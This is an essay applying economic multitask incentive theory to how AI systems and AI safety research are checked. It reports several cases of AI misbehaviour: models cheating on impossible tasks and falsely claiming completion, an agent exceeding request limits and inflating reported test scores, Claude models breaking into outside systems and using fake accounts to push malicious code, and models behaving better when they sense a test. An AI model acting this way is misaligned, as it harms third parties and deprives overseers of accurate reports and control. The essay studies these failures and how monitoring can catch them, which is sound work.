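Both tasks are equally tiring per hour, so the worker spends every hour on the one that pays the higher rate. To get some work on both, the employer has to set the two rates, p and q, equal. If nobody can measure the second task, q is zero, so p has to be zero too. The best contract is then a fixed wage, as long as people will do a reasonable day's work for one.

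An employer with a poor measure of the second task can still pay for results on it, but the worker's income then depends partly on luck. In the model, that risk costs ½rq²σ², where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, q is the rate of pay for results, and σ is the typical size of the measurement error. Doubling the error quadruples that cost if the rate of pay stays the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should pay less for results on any one task when the other tasks competing for the worker's time are harder to measure.

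Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for the chatbot report. Crisp work, such as rerunning the code and checking the citations, takes c of them. Fuzzy work, such as thinking about which patients the tests left out, takes f. Let the value of the review be

2√c + 6√f.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The split is best when one more hour would add the same amount to either task, so 1/√c = 3/√f, which makes f nine times c.

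| Crisp hours | Fuzzy hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.3 |

If the company pays only for crisp work, it gets the result in the bottom row. The reviewer still works all ten hours and completes more checks than under the best split, so the company would record an improvement. These weights are invented, but the problem arises even if fuzzy work is no more valuable than crisp work. If both weights were 4, spending all ten hours on crisp work would still reduce the value from 17.9 to 12.6.

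### Models, researchers and reviewers

The economic model fits AI training only loosely. A language model doesn't get tired, and training it on one task doesn't have to make it worse at another. A model that learns to write correct experiments may also get better at spotting flawed ones, so rewarding work that is easy to check would help with work that isn't. Training on rewards also has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because it changes a model only through its scores. The closest a developer can come is to leave a task out of the rewards and rely on what the model learned elsewhere.

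The trade-off is more plausible within a single piece of work. An agent has limited time and space for a report, so if its score depends on the number of conversations it runs, it has a reason to run more of them instead of thinking about who the patients are. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics changed in a similar way, giving more complete but less accurate answers.

The theory is a better fit for the people who oversee AI, because their hours are limited. Ding and colleagues' survey of automated research hints at how developers use theirs. Developers had released code for most of the 24 systems, but they reported a method of checking that findings were new for only 38%. Of nine systems that ran the whole research cycle by themselves, seven only repeated runs mechanically, and for one the developers claimed validation without an outside check. The ninth system had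 outside validation but predates language-model agents.

We would expect this if developers do the easy checks and stop there. But it doesn't establish that they replaced better checks with easy ones, since they might otherwise have checked nothing. Ding and colleagues also warn that their two readers agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

### What happens to the hours a machine saves

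Machine checks could also do the opposite and free experts for the work that needs them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, even if the two workers are identical. The employer can then pay for results in the first job without drawing attention away from the second. Having a program rerun code is an extreme version of this split, because the program does only measurable tasks.

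In the example, suppose a program does as much crisp work as a person could do in ten hours, which is worth 6.3. If the reviewer spends all ten hours on fuzzy work, that adds 19.0, for a total of 25.3, compared with at most 20 for the reviewer alone. But if the reports pass every automatic check, the company may decide that it needs less of the reviewer's time. If it keeps five hours or fewer, the total falls below 20, and the company is worse off than without the program.

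Jain and colleagues found a gain from dividing the work this way, with people judging only the cases that an AI rater was unsure about, but the larger follow-up found no consistent gain. Whether machine checks help or hurt here depends on whether an organisation would keep its experts' spare hours for harder questions, which neither study tested.

### A convincing safety assessment that is wrong

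Bowkis and colleagues apply the worry about fuzzy work to a case where mistakes could be catastrophic. Some researchers hope that AI agents will do much of the work of making later, more capable agents safe. In one version of the plan, people first confirm that an early agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. That agent helps study its successor, which helps study the next one, and so on. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts the agent to work.

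Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent sabotages the research, and they set aside the possibility that the research fails and everyone knows it. They worry that honest agents and careful people could still produce an assessment that looks sound but is badly wrong.

Developers can't safely test a very capable agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how much they can learn about the agent from the results. Human judgement may be systematically wrong on questions like this. An agent trained on human approval learns to make arguments that people accept, so the mistakes left in its work will mostly be the ones people miss.

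Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read, and people may be unable to understand some of their arguments. If agents start inventing the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that uses it.

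Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as happened with the aether. Researchers who misjudge a dangerous AI system might discover their mistake only by releasing the system.

Some of the evidence comes from developers' own reports. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, which made the false claims easy to catch. The argument is about errors nobody catches, so by definition there are no direct examples of them.

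The argument also shows only that this could happen, not how likely it is. A developer might get a warning first, if a slightly misaligned agent did minor but visible harm before a more capable one did anything worse. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that misalignment in models at the time was often easy to catch, because the models stated their intentions in their written reasoning or did something obviously deceptive. They doubt this will last as models become more capable.

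### Ten checks that share a flaw

Even if every study in a safety assessment is correct as far as it goes, people can go wrong in adding them up. Suppose ten checks each miss 10% of dangers. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss a given danger is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the checks share a flaw that makes every one of them miss it:

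| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

After the third check, further checks of the same kind barely reduce the risk. An eleventh check that doesn't share the flaw would reduce it from 5% to 0.5%, even if it also misses one danger in ten.

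The difference has an enormous effect on the final estimate. Suppose the company starts with a 20% suspicion that its chatbot is dangerous, and a safe chatbot would pass every check. If the chatbot passes all ten and the company treats them as independent, it will put the remaining risk at one in 40 billion. If the company allows for the shared flaw, it will put the risk at one in 81. The flaw here would be that every test set consists of fluent, complete sentences.

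In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an agent writes ten papers that each give some evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Reviewers can also share assumptions, and agents with the same training can share mistakes, much as nine AI judges can provide only about as much independent evidence as two. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others don't show up when researchers compare papers two at a time. For example, if you toss two coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are unrelated when compared in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

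The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, the arguments in every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

Methods such as debate don't yet solve this. They break a claim into parts that a judge can handle, but a safety assessment has to recombine them, and the parts are probabilities that may depend on one another. A developer could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. This would give human reviewers far less to read. But a flaw shared by all the original papers would survive, because a good summary would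 let the second agent predict their mistaken conclusions too.

### What verifiable rewards improve and what they make worse

Training on automatic checks makes models better at checkable work. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept this for mathematics and code, but argue that developers often overstate the gains. Some developers compare many attempts by the trained model with one or a few by the original. When both models get the same number of attempts, several well-known gaps between them shrink or vanish, which suggests that training mainly taught the model to find answers it could already produce. Other studies found that longer training led to solutions the original model never reached, so it remains unclear whether training adds new abilities.

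Among the side effects, Tu and colleagues report that models become less willing to leave a question unanswered. They tested several models on factual questions:

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, ordinary version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same, trained on examples of reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| A version trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
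| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Shared questions are those that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better. The Qwen models stopped saying "I don't know" but didn't become more accurate. That would be a serious fault in a medical chatbot, which should admit when it can't tell indigestion from a heart attack.

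But the table doesn't show that verifiable rewards alone are to blame. Qwen already left almost no questions unanswered after training on examples, and DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. Tu and colleagues agree that these problems are neither inevitable nor unique to verifiable rewards. They also found conflicting evidence on following instructions. In several studies, models got worse at it, especially in long answers, but in another, training on checkable instructions improved performance on new ones.

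*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tests more directly what happens to a requirement that the reward leaves out. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to complete jobs using its own computing and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software didn't enforce it, and extra requests got more work done. One version of the model earned rewards only for work, while another also lost a fixed amount if the record showed any violation.

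| | Before training | Rewarded for work | Also penalised for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the limit (1 is the maximum) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when more requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model rewarded only for work became more capable but much less obedient. A developer who tested it only on how much it got done would have seen nothing but progress. In another task, the agent had to repair software and report test results. Its reported score rose almost to the maximum while it did less real repair.

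The model learned to cheat even when violations were profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks. It eventually made a profitable violation in 97.9% of attempts at the limited-requests task.

The penalty supports the case for machine checks, because it needed no human judgement and its effect carried over to unfamiliar work. On 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed partway through, the penalised model finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model rewarded only for work. Bad habits also carried over. On an outside benchmark, a model trained only for work kept using test answers that the rules required it to remove. Shen's results come from one small model, and nobody has tested whether larger ones change as much.

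A program could still check whether the agent had followed the rules in the changing-evidence tasks, so those tasks don't show whether skill at crisp work carries over to fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that it will if models are trained on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' good writing may not support this view, because people can judge writing fairly well, so developers could train models on human feedback about similar tasks.

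A developer could also pick a checkable task that closely resembles the fuzzy one. For example, it could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. And without a way to judge the new test, the developer can't tell whether the skill carried over. A better theory of training might help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. But to use it on a trait like good research judgement, somebody would still have to recognise the trait.

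### Break-ins that the logs recorded

Many of the worst things an AI agent could do are clear-cut. If it breaks into a hospital's computers or copies itself to another machine, a log may record the commands, and a program can search the log. Several incidents in 2026 tested how much such searches help.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

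People could establish from logs what the models had done, but only once they searched the right ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that had also involved internet access. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. Checkable evidence of the fourth incident had therefore been in the files for about seven months, and the final search relied partly on an AI judge from the same family as the models under investigation.

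The logs weren't enough to determine why the models had done it. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), described the problems as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with a failure of Anthropic's security.

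Anthropic judged a separate case more harshly in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the developer to approve it. Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty.

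Fake accounts are as easy to find in a log as a break-in, but whether they amount to dishonesty depends partly on whether the model thought it was deceiving a person or taking part in an exercise. The institute examined this in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is evidence against the idea that the model didn't know better, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it.

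Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Counting attacks can't settle that disagreement, which matters because models that behave well only when they recognise a test may still attack in ordinary use.

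Overseers can sometimes act before settling such questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers rely on restrictions when they can't measure performance well. Similarly, the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests, which limits the harm whether a model is reckless or dishonest.

The incidents therefore support the claim that many grave harms leave checkable traces. They aren't evidence about the failure that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which an agent honestly writes a mistaken safety assessment. That agent breaks no rule, and its log would contain nothing suspicious for a program to find.

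### One number for capability

A second dispute from 2026 concerns using a precise measure as a limit. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. About a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

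Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th word of a text with n words, its perplexity is

e^(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Lower is better, so a limit would forbid training a model whose perplexity falls below a set level. (Models actually predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

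The measure is attractive because a program can compute it and because it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he objected to basing a limit on it because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

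Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan also warns. The multitask model likewise predicts that restricting one way of making progress shifts effort to the others.

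Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much this would matter. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the leading ones (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held elsewhere, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure this would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if reinforcement learning became the only way to improve them.

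Developers could also game the measure fairly easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. A subtler change could pass unnoticed. If a developer made a model with a perplexity of 8 treat one word in every hundred as a one-in-a-million event, its perplexity would rise to about 9, making it look weaker than it is.

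To catch this, someone competent would have to read the developer's training methods and data and decide what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, for example, so the exact number would depend on a judgement call.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, though they prefer others. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses, and consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also think a limit that covers only part of the problem is incomplete rather than harmful, unless it displaces better rules, and that the benefit of having any standard to build on probably outweighs that risk. But developers could keep discovering better methods without using them while the limit lasted, then advance very quickly once it ended.

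Pachocki's proposal also requires deciding when developers may cross each limit. A program can report that a model has reached a limit. But the safety of the arrangement depends on whether people understand and can monitor the model well enough to go further, which is much harder to quantify.

### When a bad judge is worse than none

Crisp measures miss a lot, which may be a reason for developers to have somebody judge the fuzzy work as well. People who favor using only crisp checks object that a bad judge gives false assurance. They argue that a company will be careful if it knows nobody has assessed its chatbot's safety, but may not be if a poor judge has approved it.

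Suppose 20% of safety reports are unsound. A judge approves 95% of the sound ones but also 90% of the unsound ones, because the flaws are hard to see. Among approved reports, the unsound share is

0.18/(0.18 + 0.76), or about 19%.

The company learns almost nothing from the approval. If it releases the chatbot to a million people because of that approval, when it would otherwise have run only a small trial, hiring the judge has made patients less safe.

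Several findings make this a realistic danger. Tu and colleagues report that small changes to an AI judge's setup, such as reordering the options, can change scores by as much as the improvements researchers announce. People don't reliably make up for such weaknesses, since Shi and colleagues' raters caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when the AI helped them.

The rubric experiments suggest that rewarding agents for a bad judge's approval would do more damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about poorly measured tasks suggests a compromise in which the company asks people to judge the fuzzy parts of a report but doesn't use their verdicts to train the agent or pay its developer. That removes much of the incentive to mislead the judge, though the agent may have learned to write persuasively in earlier training.

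Shen prefers inspectable evidence to an AI judge's unexplained verdict, because a reviewer can then see which action broke which requirement. For the chatbot, a useful judge would point out which patients are missing instead of giving the report a score. The company could then have someone write fifty messages in the voice of frightened people with misleading symptoms and see how the chatbot replies. A doctor would still have to decide how many bad replies are too many, but would be looking at the right evidence.
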